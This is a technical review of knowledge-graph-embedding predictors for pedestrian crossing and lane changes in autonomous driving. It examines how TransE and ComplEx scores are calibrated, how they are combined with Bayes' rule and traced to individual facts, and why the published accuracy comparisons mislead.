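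The settings come from three papers. In *Explainable Lane Change Prediction for Near-Crash Scenarios Using Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues (2025) end training after five checks without improvement. In *Knowledge-based explainable pedestrian behavior predictor*, Melo, Herrera-Quintero and colleagues (2024) vary the number of corruptions with the dataset and the size of the graph. In *Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning*, Melo, Martín and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same settings for pedestrians hidden from the camera.

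| Predictor | Model | Dimensions | Corruptions per true triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | TransE | 100 | 5 |
| Pedestrian crossing | ComplEx | 150 | 5 to 20 |
| Hidden pedestrians | ComplEx | 150 | 15 |

Later studies have kept the lane-change approach. Manzour, Elias and colleagues (2025) ran an embedding-based predictor on real hardware, and the 2026 merging simulations still use TransE with 100 dimensions.

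A good MRR does not guarantee good forecasts. In the pedestrian graph, only about one triple in nine records whether the person crossed, while the others record features, the order of frames and so on. If the held-back triples are a random sample, training stops when the model is good at completing the graph in general, which may not be when it best predicts crossings.

### Many pedestrians with one value

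TransE has trouble when many entities share a value. Suppose two pedestrians are walking, and only one of them is looking at the car. For both MOTION triples to score a perfect 0, the pedestrians must be at the same point, exactly one MOTION step from Walk. One ATTENTION step from that point would then have to reach both Looking and NotLooking, so these two values would also be at the same point.

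As a compromise, training can put the pedestrians 0.5 to either side of the ideal point for walkers, and choose the gaze vectors so that the ideal points for Looking and NotLooking are 2 to either side of that same point. Both MOTION triples then score −0.5, the true ATTENTION triples −1.5 and the false ones −2.5. The true triples score higher than the false ones, although no true triple fits perfectly.

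The problem is much worse in the real graphs. *Vehicle Lane Change Prediction based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Bayesian Inference* (Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues, 2023), which presents the first version of the lane-change predictor, links the generic node "vehicle" to 39,304 numbered vehicles through the relation HAS_CHILD. TransE pulls all of them towards a single point, even though some are moving left and others right. A hundred dimensions make it much easier than two to balance these constraints, but the conflict remains.

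ComplEx avoids this problem because no single point is ideal. In the example above, pedestrians at (1 + i, 2) and (2 + 2i, 0) both score 4 for Walk but can still differ on everything else. Melo and colleagues chose ComplEx because of the kinds of relation in their graph.

### A pedestrian without a vector

Training produces vectors only for entities in the graph, so a pedestrian the car has never encountered has none, and a random vector would give random scores. Adding the pedestrian to the graph and retraining would take longer than the second or so available. In the lane-change graph, even a familiar car has this problem, because it gets a new number in every frame.

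The Alcalá predictors therefore use the generic node. They score triples that link this node to a feature, such as (Pedestrian, LOCATION, NearFromCurb), and triples that link a feature to an outcome, such as (NearFromCurb, ACTION, crossRoad), then combine the results with Bayes' rule. Without the added if–then rules, a pedestrian forecast uses the vectors of 22 entities: the generic node, 19 feature values and two outcomes. The thousands of vectors for recorded pedestrians affect the forecast only through their influence on those 22 vectors during training.

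### Why a score is not a probability

Bayes' rule requires probabilities, but embedding scores can be any size. The sigmoid function converts a score to a value between 0 and 1, but TransE scores are never above 0, so the result is never above 0.5, even for a perfect fit. In the TransE example, the true triple gets σ(−0.5) = 0.38 and the false one gets σ(−5) = 0.007. The order is right, but 0.38 is oddly low for a fact that fits almost perfectly.

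Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 70 of every 100 triples with a probability of 0.7 are true. Tabacof and Costabello tested this on three general-purpose datasets, in which half of the test triples were true. They treated a sigmoid value above 0.5 as a prediction that the triple was true. TransE's accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.7%, no better than guessing, as expected since its sigmoid values can never exceed 0.5. ComplEx's values can, but its accuracy was only 50% to 61%.

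They also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. On WN11, a dataset of relations between words, TransE's raw sigmoid values scored 0.443, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time.

Miscalibrated probabilities are simple to correct if labelled examples are available. Platt scaling replaces σ(s) with σ(as + b) and learns a and b from held-out triples. With a = 1 and b = 3, the two example triples would get 0.92 and 0.12. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. On WN11, Platt scaling cut TransE's Brier score from 0.443 to 0.089 and raised its accuracy to 88.8%. ComplEx reached only 60.6% accuracy on the same dataset, because calibration can stretch and shift the scores but cannot correct the order of badly ranked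 triples.

Many graphs contain no triples known to be false. For these graphs, Tabacof and Costabello calibrate on corrupted triples, but the user must supply the base rate α, the share of triples that are true in the population of interest. If α is wrong, all the probabilities are wrong. With η corruptions per true triple, each true triple gets the weight η and each corrupted one gets 1/α − 1. For 100 true triples, five corruptions of each and a base rate of 0.2, the true triples have a total weight of 500 and the corrupted ones 2,000, so the true triples carry the required 20% of the weight.

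Driving graphs have an advantage here because calibration could use real negatives. If a pedestrian is recorded as looking at the car, "not looking" is known to be false, and if a pedestrian crossed, noCrossRoad is known to be false. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020) also describes methods that calibrate all the possible relations between two entities together. The same idea could apply to the choice between left, right and staying in lane.

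Neither Manzour and colleagues nor Melo and colleagues describe a calibration step for their predictions. Both take the software's evaluation of each triple as its probability. Using MRR to decide when to stop training does not replace calibration, because MRR depends only on the order of the triples. On one of Tabacof and Costabello's datasets, TransE had an MRR of 0.169 with the self-adversarial loss and 0.371 with another loss, but after Platt scaling, the probabilities were worse with the other loss.

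If the scores were calibrated, 70% of triples scored 0.7 would be true. That still would not give the share of people near the curb who cross, which is the kind of quantity the forecast requires.

### Early tests on driving data

In *An Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Autonomous Driving Data*, Wickramarachchi, Henson and Sheth (2020) made what they believed was the first attempt to evaluate embeddings in this field. They built graphs at three levels of detail from nuScenes and a similar dataset from Lyft, and compared TransE with two other models, RESCAL and HolE. HolE compresses the products of all pairs of coordinates into one vector. RESCAL did not scale to the nuScenes graphs. They evaluated how the vectors were arranged rather than any forecast. One measure checks whether the average vector of all humans points the same way as the vector for the class Human.

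More detailed graphs generally gave better-organised vectors, and the group concluded that TransE captured both types and relations best. The evidence on relations is weaker than this conclusion implies, because the measure was how closely h + r points towards t, which is almost exactly what TransE is trained to achieve. The group suspected that such measures favour TransE. On the most detailed graph from each dataset, HolE still scored higher than TransE for seven of the eleven relations, though it did very badly on some of the others.

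A year later the group tried a practical task, predicting which types of object are missing from a scene. For example, a perception system that detects a ball rolling into a residential street might infer that a child is near. Wickramarachchi, Henson and Sheth (2021), in *Knowledge-infused Learning for Entity Prediction in Driving Scenes*, added a direct link from each scene to every type of object in it, held back some of these links and tested whether models could restore them. On PandaSet, a dataset from Silicon Valley, HolE ranked the right type first in 87% of cases, compared with 16% for TransE. On nuScenes, HolE did so in 11% of cases and the best model, ConvKB, in 31%.

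The 87% is probably weak evidence that the model could find a child whom the cameras have missed. The group held back individual triples, not whole objects. If the link from a scene to the type Bus was missing, the graph would usually still show that bus 4 was in the scene and that it was a bus, so the model could restore the link. When the group removed the individual objects and kept only the links to types, HolE's Hits@1 dropped from 0.87 to 0.11. TransE did best on this reduced graph, with an accuracy of 29%, compared with 27% for simple rules about which types tend to occur together.

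The 2024 hidden-pedestrian study by Melo and colleagues comes closer to the real problem. They collected 99 videos, 40 from roads in Spain and 59 from the CARLA simulator, many with someone hidden behind a vehicle or vegetation. Their model uses indirect signs, such as a nearby car braking next to a zebra crossing, to predict whether a hidden pedestrian will be in the scene 30 frames later. It reached an F1 of 0.91, while two neural networks that used only the images scored 0.51 and 0.49.

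That is a large gap, but the comparison was uneven. People had labelled the zebra crossings and surroundings by hand, and the simulator supplied the speeds of its cars, while the image networks had none of this information. A simple classifier working from the same labels would have shown how much the embeddings contributed. The test set was also small, with eight real videos and nine simulated ones. When the model trained on both kinds and ran on the real videos, it found every hidden pedestrian, but 37% of its alarms were false.

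### Numbers without names

The graph is readable and the vectors are not. An engineer might hope that the first coordinate of each vector measures something like danger, but nothing in TransE ties a coordinate to a meaning. Rotate every vector in the earlier example by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The pedestrian moves to (−2, 1), the MOTION step becomes (1, 2) and Walk moves to (−1.4, 3.3). The step now ends at (−1, 3), which is still 0.5 from Walk. Stand is still 5 away. In general, for any rotation Q,

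‖Qh + Qr − Qt‖ = ‖Q(h + r − t)‖ = ‖h + r − t‖

All the vectors' coordinates can change without changing any score, so two models could make identical forecasts with no coordinate values in common.

This argument assumes Euclidean distance. Some versions of TransE instead add up the absolute differences between coordinates, and most rotations change those sums. Reordering the coordinates or reversing their signs in the same way in every vector still leaves the scores unchanged. In both versions, adding 100 to the first coordinate of every entity also changes no score, so a large value there means nothing by itself. Similarly, multiplying the first coordinate of every entity by i leaves all ComplEx scores unchanged, because taking the complex conjugate of the object's vector cancels the effect.

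The relative positions of vectors can still be informative. Wickramarachchi and colleagues found that vectors for stopped, moving and parked cars clustered around those for cars. They also looked for the two moments from different drives with the most similar vectors. The two they found look quite different, as one has a row of barriers and the other a row of stopped cars. A person can guess what the moments have in common, but the vectors don't show why they are similar.

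It is also hard to trace a score to the recordings behind it. If (NearFromCurb, ACTION, crossRoad) scores high, the score can't be traced to particular pedestrians, because thousands of triples have affected the vectors involved. With a count of people near the curb, an engineer could look up every case. An engineer can still read the score of a named triple in an embedding, so the Alcalá group explains its forecasts by comparing such scores. Other researchers have developed separate methods for explaining an embedding's output.

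## Predicting with Bayes' rule and tracing the result to facts

The Alcalá software predicts what the pedestrian at the curb will do by scoring 17 triples, then multiplying and dividing the scores. The arithmetic is simple enough that a person can split the result into one number per fact. These numbers are the most direct explanation the method offers, but their value depends on whether the scores behave like the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires.

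### Seventeen scores

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h, such as "this pedestrian will cross", given some evidence e:

P(h|e) = P(h) × P(e|h) / P(e)

P(h), the prior, is the probability of crossing before the software considers anything about this pedestrian. P(e|h) is the probability that someone who crosses fits the evidence, and P(e) is the probability that any pedestrian does. Melo and colleagues treat the evidence as separate facts and multiply:

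P(e|h) = P(e₁|h) × P(e₂|h) × … × P(e₅|h)

P(e) = P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … × P(e₅)

Every factor is the score of one triple. The prior is the score of (Pedestrian, ACTION, crossRoad), and each fact needs two more triples:

| Fact | Triple for P(eᵢ) | Triple for eᵢ given crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Near the curb | (Pedestrian, LOCATION, NearFromCurb) | (NearFromCurb, ACTION, crossRoad) |
| Walking | (Pedestrian, MOTION, Walk) | (Walk, ACTION, crossRoad) |
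| Not looking | (Pedestrian, ATTENTION, NotLooking) | (NotLooking, ACTION, crossRoad) |
| Facing left | (Pedestrian, ORIENTATION, LeftDirection) | (LeftDirection, ACTION, crossRoad) |
| Middle distance from the car | (Pedestrian, EGO_DISTANCE, MiddleDisToEgoVeh) | (MiddleDisToEgoVeh, ACTION, crossRoad) |

The software repeats the calculation with noCrossRoad in place of crossRoad and predicts the outcome with the higher result. The two calculations together use 2 scores for the priors, 5 for the middle column and 10 for the right-hand column. The lane-change predictor does the same for three manoeuvres, using 31 scores with 7 features and 51 with 12.

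### One term per fact

Suppose we divide the result for crossing (C) by the result for not crossing (N). Both contain the same P(e), so it cancels. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

log [P(C|e) / P(N|e)] = log [P(C) / P(N)] + Σ log [P(eᵢ|C) / P(eᵢ|N)]

Each fact adds one term to the sum. The term is positive if the fact fits crossing better than not crossing, negative if it fits not crossing better, and zero if it fits both equally well. The forecast is "cross" if the sum is above zero.

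Each term depends on only one fact. The five pedestrian features have 19 possible values in total, so 19 terms and one prior determine the forecast for all 600 possible descriptions. In the version without if–then rules, an engineer could write the whole predictor as a table of these 20 numbers. The lane-change predictor with 12 features has 38 values and needs two comparisons, left against staying and right against staying, so its table would have 78 numbers, including two priors. Such a table makes a predictor much easier to inspect than a readable graph does, because it replaces thousands of unreadable vectors without changing any forecast.

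### The pedestrian at the curb

Melo and colleagues use this pedestrian as their example and list the triples but not the scores, so the numbers below are invented. Equal priors are realistic for their graph because they balanced the training data between people who crossed and people who didn't.

| | Given crossing | Given not crossing | Ratio | Term (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
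| Near the curb | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | +0.69 |
| Walking | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 | +0.41 |
| Not looking | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Facing left | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Middle distance from the car | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 | +0.22 |
| Total | | | 3.00 | +1.10 |

A ratio of 3 to 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.75, so the forecast is "cross". Closeness to the curb counts most, followed by walking. The averted gaze counts slightly against crossing, so the explanation "they will cross because they have not noticed the car" would misstate how this predictor uses gaze.

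The same table shows why the pedestrian is predicted to cross rather than stay. Only the averted gaze favours not crossing, and its value of 0.22 is far smaller than the 1.32 in favour of crossing.

Answering a "what if?" question requires the scores for other values. Suppose the scores given crossing and given not crossing are 0.52 and 0.40 for looking, 0.15 and 0.45 for standing, and 0.15 and 0.30 for a middle distance from the curb.

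| Change to the pedestrian | New ratio | Probability of crossing | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the car | 4.88 | 0.83 | cross |
| Standing | 0.67 | 0.40 | not cross |
| Middle distance from the curb | 0.75 | 0.43 | not cross |
| Location unknown | 1.50 | 0.60 | cross |

The last two rows both concern the location, but they give opposite forecasts. Leaving out the fact that the pedestrian is near the curb removes a term of +0.69. Moving the pedestrian away from the curb replaces that term with −0.69, which is twice as large a change. Calling closeness to the curb "necessary" for the forecast is therefore ambiguous unless the explanation specifies which of these changes is meant.

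### A published trace for a lane change

In *Explainable Lane Change Prediction for Near-Crash Scenarios*, Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues (2025) trace one forecast of a left lane change to two facts: the car is moving straight, and it is at high risk of hitting the car ahead. They compare each fact's score across three manoeuvres: changing left, staying in lane and changing right. The high risk ahead scores higher with a left change than with the other two, but moving straight does not. They conclude that the risk ahead is the main reason for the forecast.

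The comparison is appropriate, but the order of the scores is not enough to support the conclusion. If several of the predictor's 12 facts favoured a left lane change, only the sizes of their terms would show which mattered most.

When a car can move left, move right or stay in its lane, explaining a predicted left change means explaining both why it would move left rather than stay and why it would move left rather than right. The reasons for one may have little to do with the reasons for the other. In a scene from the 2023 paper by Manzour and colleagues, the risk from the car ahead on the right rose from low to medium. The probability of a right change fell, and the probabilities of changing left and staying in the lane rose. The higher risk helps to explain why the car would go left rather than right, but it may not help to explain why it wouldn't stay in its lane.

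Comparing two moments can be even more informative. In the overtaking scene, Hussien and colleagues say the prediction switched to a left lane change because the risk from behind dropped. If the other six categories stayed the same, their terms cancel when we subtract one moment's sum from the other's, and the whole difference comes from that drop in risk.

In *Real-World Deployment of a Lane Change Prediction Architecture*, Manzour, Elias and colleagues (2025) computed the forecast for every combination of categories in advance and saved the results as a table in a file. A small computer on a model car then only had to look up the right row. An engineer can answer a what-if question just by looking up a different row.

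The group studied how each input affected the forecast on a two-lane road and found that high risk from the car ahead dominates. When that risk is high, the predictor forecasts a change to the left lane even if a car there also poses a high risk. Some drivers do swerve into an occupied lane, but the finding may partly reflect how the group collected its data. The risky manoeuvres in the training data come from 50 simulated scenes. All 50 are lane changes that ended in a collision or a near miss, and none shows a driver who braked in response to the same danger.

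In the same hardware test, a golf cart served as the car whose manoeuvre the system had to forecast. The cart measured only its TTC and headway to the vehicle in front. The group fixed the other ten inputs in advance, including that the left lane was free. A trace of a forecast from this test would list all 12 inputs as facts, though ten were assumed, so it could correctly show what the predictor used and still mislead a reader about the road.

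### Facts that overlap

Hussien and colleagues state that they consider each piece of evidence independent, but their method makes two independence assumptions. The formula for P(e|h) requires the facts to be independent among people who cross, and separately among people who don't. The formula for P(e) requires them to be independent among all pedestrians. Facts that are useful for forecasting normally can't satisfy both assumptions.

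For example, suppose the prior is 0.5, and each of two facts has a probability of 0.9 for people who cross and 0.1 for people who don't. Half of all pedestrians then fit each fact, so the formula gives P(e) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and

P(h|e) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.25 = 1.62

which is impossible for a probability. The mistake is in P(e). Someone who fits the first fact probably crosses, and therefore probably fits the second fact too. The correct value is

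P(e) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

and the probability of crossing is 0.405 / 0.41 = 0.988. One can get the same answer by computing the result for each outcome with the faulty formula, here 1.62 and 0.02, and dividing each by their sum. This is called normalising.

The error can't change which outcome is forecast, because the formula divides by the same wrong P(e) for both. It can matter if the car acts on the number itself, for instance by braking whenever the probability of crossing exceeds 0.8. In the invented example above, the published formula gives 0.79 for crossing and 0.26 for not crossing, which add up to 1.05. The lane-change group may normalise its results. In the 2023 scene, a fact about the right lane lowered one probability and raised the other two, as normalising would, although the paper's equations don't include that step.

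The other assumption can change the forecast, because the product counts the same evidence twice if two facts largely repeat each other. The predictor with 12 features uses both TTC and time headway to the car ahead. Headway is the gap divided by the car's own speed, so if the gap halves while the speeds stay the same, headway and TTC both halve. In their 2026 paper on causes, Manzour and colleagues themselves criticise treating gap, relative speed and TTC as independent inputs, and instead use a model that represents the dependence between them.

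The if–then rules in the larger pedestrian graph make double counting worse. Each rule combines facts that the predictor already has. Hussien and colleagues describe the rules as additional evidence for the Bayesian calculation and credit them with making the predictor more robust. Their own example is a pedestrian who is near the curb, walking and facing left, and three rules apply:

- facing left, near the curb and walking
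- facing left and near the curb
- near the curb and walking

All three rules would also apply to the pedestrian in our example. Suppose we include each rule in the product as another fact, with a ratio equal to the product of its parts' ratios. We then count closeness to the curb four times and walking three times. The total ratio rises from 3 to 54, and the probability of crossing rises from 0.75 to 0.98, even though we have observed nothing new about the pedestrian.

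Rules have one real advantage because they can express combinations of facts. Whether "facing left" means facing the road depends on the side of the street. Suppose the group added that side as a sixth fact. Facing left would still be about equally common among pedestrians who cross and those who don't, and so would being on the right-hand side. Both terms would be near zero, and so would their sum, even though the two facts together are strong evidence. A rule such as "facing left and on the right-hand side" can represent this combined evidence, which a sum with one term per fact cannot do, but the rule should then replace the separate facts in the prediction.

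### Are the scores conditional probabilities?

So far, we have assumed that the score of (NearFromCurb, ACTION, crossRoad) is the probability that someone who crosses is near the curb. This differs from the triple's literal reading, in which a place near the curb crosses the road. Manzour and colleagues explain how they interpret such triples in their 2023 paper. For (highRiskPreceding, INTENTION_IS, LLC), where LLC stands for a left lane change, they ask how probable it is that a vehicle has a risky car ahead, given that it is moving left.

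The embedding does not enforce that reading. The model gives the triple a single score, and one could equally read it as the probability of a left change given high risk ahead. The two probabilities can be very different. Suppose that of 100 pedestrians, 50 cross and 10 are running, and that 9 of those 10 cross. The probability of crossing given running is 0.9, but the probability of running given crossing is 9/50, or 0.18.

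With equal priors, the confusion does not harm the forecast. The ratio of crossing to not crossing is 9 either way, 0.9/0.1 or 0.18/0.02. Melo and colleagues' data is balanced, so their forecasts are not affected. The lane-change graph is less balanced, with 19,109 training samples of cars staying in lane and 8,906 of cars moving left, a ratio of 2.15. With seven completely uninformative facts, the correct ratio would still be 2.15. But if the scores behaved like probabilities of the manoeuvre given each fact, each fact's factor would include the base rate again, and the ratio would be 2.15 to the power of 8, or about 450.

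The scores may not be probabilities in either direction, because training never presents the triples being scored as true. In the lane-change graph, each of the 39,304 vehicle nodes has nine triples, which link it to the generic node, its manoeuvre and its seven features. The total is 353,736, exactly the number of triples that Manzour and colleagues used for training and validation. This means that no triple in those data links a feature directly to a manoeuvre. The data also lack links from the generic vehicle to a manoeuvre or a feature, which supply the priors and P(e).

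A triple such as (highRiskPreceding, INTENTION_IS, LLC) can appear in training only as a false triple, in the rare case that the software picks highRiskPreceding to replace a vehicle that moved left.

The score can still carry information, since the feature and the manoeuvre are linked through thousands of vehicles. But with TransE it can also be wrong. Here is an extreme case with only one coordinate:

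- Cars that move left all have high risk ahead, and their vectors are at 2. Cars that stay in lane have low risk ahead and are at 0.
- INTENTION_IS is a step of +1, so the left change is at 3 and staying in lane is at 1.
- The relation for TTC with the car ahead is a step of −3, so high risk is at 2 − 3 = −1.

Every recorded triple fits perfectly. To score high risk ahead against the two manoeuvres, the predictor starts at −1 and takes the INTENTION_IS step to 0, which is 3 away from the left change and 1 away from staying in lane. It therefore ranks staying in lane above the left change, although every car with high risk ahead moved left.

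The error occurs because the INTENTION_IS step should start from a vehicle, but the predictor started it from a feature. If the predictor first undid the TTC step, it would go from −1 back to 2 and then to 3, which is exactly where the left change is. The problem is probably milder in 100 dimensions, because two unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular, so the missing step adds about the same distance to every manoeuvre. The TransE predictor's good test results suggest that its scores are mostly in the right order.

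ComplEx has a similar problem, with a leftover rotation instead of a leftover step. When Manzour and colleagues tried it on lane changes with the same Bayesian calculation, its F1 score for predictions three seconds ahead was 12%, compared with 93.6% for TransE. A program that predicted a right lane change for every car in their test set would also score about 12%. ComplEx may have learned the graph well, and the calculation on top of it may have failed. The pedestrian predictor also uses ComplEx with this calculation and does far better, so the combination does not always fail.

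### From scores to numbers between 0 and 1

The published method also leaves out how scores become probabilities. Both predictors use the AmpliGraph library, and its manual for *ScoringBasedEmbeddingModel* describes three relevant functions. The "predict" function returns raw scores, which range from about −1.07 to 3.28 in the manual's example, and "evaluate" returns the rank of each triple among its corruptions. Only "predict_proba" returns values between 0 and 1, and the user has to calibrate the model first. The Alcalá papers plot probabilities between 0 and 1, so the scores must have been converted somehow, but the papers mention only the library's evaluation method.

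The forecast can depend on how we convert the TransE scores. Suppose one fact scores −0.5 with a left change and −1.7 with staying in lane, while a second fact scores −6 and −5. If we convert each score s to eˢ, the log ratios of left change to staying in lane are +1.2 and −1.0 for the two facts, and their sum favors a left change. If we use the sigmoid function instead, the log ratios are +0.89 and −1.00, and their sum favors staying in lane. The forecasts differ even though both conversions keep all four scores in the same order.

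Calibrating a predictor that multiplies six or more scores together is harder than the problem calibration research usually addresses, because preserving the ranking of single triples isn't enough. Some standard methods don't preserve even that ranking. *KGE Calibrator* (Yang, Timilsina and Curry, 2025) tested nine and found that five damaged it. Isotonic regression, for example, cut the share of correct answers that TransE ranked first from 65% to 53% on one dataset, while Platt scaling left it unchanged.

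Some models' scores may be easier to convert into probabilities than others. *How to Turn Your Knowledge Graph Embeddings into Generative Models* (2023) tests variants of ComplEx and a related model. On one biomedical dataset, variants restricted to non-negative values were better calibrated than the originals when the conversion rescaled scores using the lowest and highest scores in the training data, but they were poorly calibrated when it used the sigmoid function.

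Tabacof and Costabello point out that uncalibrated scores need a different threshold for each relation, so comparing a LOCATION score with a MOTION score is risky. This is less of a problem in the Alcalá method's pedestrian predictor, because those relations appear only in P(e), which cancels, and every score that affects the outcome belongs to an ACTION triple.

### What an engineer can still rely on

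The what-if answers are the most reliable. They come from running the predictor again with one category changed, so they describe its behaviour exactly, whether or not the scores are probabilities. The engineer only has to keep the input consistent, for example by switching off every rule that mentions the curb when moving a pedestrian away from it.

The terms are also faithful if they come from the converted scores the software multiplies, because they are then steps in the calculation itself, whereas a post-hoc explanation has to estimate what mattered. But the zero point is less fixed than the table suggests. With true conditional probabilities, a term of zero means that the fact is equally common among people who cross and people who don't, but with uncalibrated scores it has no fixed meaning. For example, we could add 0.5 to the term for every possible location and subtract 0.5 from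 the prior without changing any forecast, yet "near the curb" would then contribute 1.19 instead of 0.69.

Comparing two values of the same feature makes an explanation a little longer, but the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. Being near the curb rather than at a middle distance from it adds 0.69 − (−0.69), or about 1.39. Not looking rather than looking subtracts about 0.49. When facts overlap, such as closeness to the curb and the rules that contain it, it would be more honest to add up their terms and report them as one reason.

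The numbers alone don't show how pedestrians behave. A result of 0.75 can be read as a 75% chance of crossing only if someone has checked such results against what people went on to do. Similarly, a large term for closeness to the curb doesn't show that crossers are especially likely to be there. An engineer can test this by counting how many of the recorded crossers and non-crossers were near the curb and comparing the ratio with the one from the scores. If the two disagree, the term still explains why the car predicted that the pedestrian would cross, but the engineer has found a fault in the predictor.

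## How accurate these predictors are and what the graph adds

Hussien and colleagues report that making their predictors inspectable did not reduce accuracy, although many engineers expect that it would. In their preprint, which a journal published in 2025, the graph predictors have higher F1 scores than the neural networks they are compared with, for pedestrians and, from 1.5 seconds ahead, for lane changes. The pedestrian comparison does not hold up, because the scores come from test sets with very different shares of people who cross. The lane-change scores are good, but a simple decision tree scores nearly the same.

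### Who was in the test set

Here are the pedestrian scores, with a last column that the published tables don't have.

| Dataset and predictor | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Share who cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD, graph with rules | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| JAAD, graph without rules | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| JAAD, fuzzy rules alone | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
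| JAAD, C3D (neural network) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| PSI, graph with rules | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| PSI, graph without rules | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| PSI, the group's own neural network | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| PSI, fuzzy rules alone | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The other four columns determine the last one. Let s be the share of test cases in which the person crosses. The predictor misses (1 − recall) × s of all cases. It catches recall × s, and dividing that by the precision gives all its "cross" forecasts, so the false alarms are recall × s × (1/precision − 1). Misses and false alarms together make up 1 − accuracy, which gives

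s = (1 − accuracy) / (recall/precision + 1 − 2 × recall)

This share is 0.17/0.263, or 0.65, for the graph with rules on JAAD. For C3D, a network that detects patterns across a stack of video frames, it is 0.16/0.816, or 0.20. The published scores have only two decimals, so the true shares could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.69 for the graph and from 0.19 to 0.21 for C3D, but these ranges are still far apart.

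An independent count fits both numbers. Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, count 402 crossers among 648 pedestrians (62%) in the subset of JAAD with behaviour labels, and 490 among 2,580 (19%) in the full set. Hussien and colleagues took the scores for C3D and a second network, PCPA, from the literature, citing *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) for both. The networks seem to have been tested on the full set, and the graph predictor on a selection much closer to the labelled subset.

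The share of pedestrians who cross in the test set strongly affects F1. C3D caught 75% of crossers and raised a false alarm for about 14% of the others. At those rates, on a test set where 65% cross, its precision would rise from 0.57 to 0.91 and its F1 from 0.65 to 0.82, which would remove most of the graph's lead of 0.22. The graph predictor caught 88% of crossers and raised a false alarm for about 26% of the others. On a test set with the same share of crossers as C3D's, its F1 would be about 0.60.

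The comparison of accuracy is also misleading, but it favours the neural networks. C3D and PCPA have accuracies of 0.84 and 0.85, slightly above the graph's 0.83. But a program that always answers "won't cross" gets about 0.81 on the full set, while giving the same answer every time gets at most 0.65 on the graph's test set.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of crossers and the share of non-crossers that a predictor gets right, so it doesn't depend on the mix of the two. It is about 0.81 for both the graph with rules and C3D. I wouldn't call that a tie, since the non-crossers in the full set include many people who are nowhere near the road and are presumably easy to predict.

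A network tested on the labelled subset is a fairer comparison. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) reports results on both versions of JAAD for a network called ADAPT. ADAPT has an F1 of 0.76 and an accuracy of 0.91 on the full set, and an F1 of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.74 on the subset. The graph predictor scores higher than ADAPT does on the subset, with an F1 of 0.87 and an accuracy of 0.83. But it was tested on 35 videos from a selection that excluded poor visibility, so part of its lead may come from easier videos.

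In the same comparison, the decision tree's F1, precision, recall and accuracy are all 0.78 on JAAD and all 0.63 on PSI. In a test set where 75% of pedestrians cross, only a perfect predictor can have equal precision, recall and accuracy for crossers, so the tree's figures are probably averages over both outcomes. If so, the reported F1 leads of 9 and 21 points compare different quantities. In accuracy, the graph without rules leads the tree by 1 point on JAAD and 6 on PSI, and the graph with rules leads by 5 and 9.

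### A constant answer on PSI

The share of pedestrians who cross is about 0.75 in all four PSI rows of the table, so those predictors were probably tested on the same pedestrians. A program that always answers "will cross" would then have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1, an F1 of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.75. The best graph predictor has a lower F1 (0.84) and a lower accuracy (0.72).

Out of 100 pedestrians, about 75 cross, and the graph with rules predicts "cross" for 70 or 71 of them. It also predicts "cross" for 23 or 24 of the 25 who don't. Since it predicts "cross" for about 94% of both groups, its predictions are almost no help in telling who will cross.

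The scores are rounded, which weakens this conclusion slightly. If all four predictors did share a test set, the share of crossers is between about 0.73 and 0.77, and the constant program's F1 is between 0.84 and 0.87. At the low end, the constant program would match the graph's F1 and still be slightly more accurate. The graph could be labeling as few as 83% of non-crossers as crossing.

The outside network on PSI, eP2P, has an F1 of 0.66 and an accuracy of 0.76. If both figures described crossers, they would imply that fewer than half of the people cross, which is not true of this test set. Either the F1 is an average over both outcomes or eP2P was tested on different pedestrians, so the graph's reported 18-point lead over it is weak evidence that the graph predicts better.

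Predictors from outside the Alcalá group share this weakness. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intention with Feature Fusion and Spatio-Temporal Attention* (2021) presents a neural network that scored an F1 of 0.74 on JAAD's labelled subset, the best in the paper's comparison. Because 62% of the pedestrians in that subset cross, always answering "will cross" gives an F1 of 0.77, which is higher.

On JAAD, by contrast, the constant answer would have an F1 of 0.79 and an accuracy of 0.65, well below the graph's scores, so the predictor has learned something about those pedestrians. What it learned may not carry over to other streets. Gesnouin and colleagues trained eleven neural networks on either JAAD or PIE and tested them on the other. Every network did much worse on the new dataset, and some did worse than random guesses in proportion to the class sizes. Hussien and colleagues built a separate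 graph for each dataset and tested it on videos from that same dataset.

### Reused videos and the value of rules

The 2024 conference version has a more common flaw, which is that more than four-fifths of its test videos were also used to build the predictor. Melo and colleagues chose 284 JAAD videos, used 232 of them to build the graph and extract the rules, and then tested on all 284. The predictor's F1 score on that test was 0.82.

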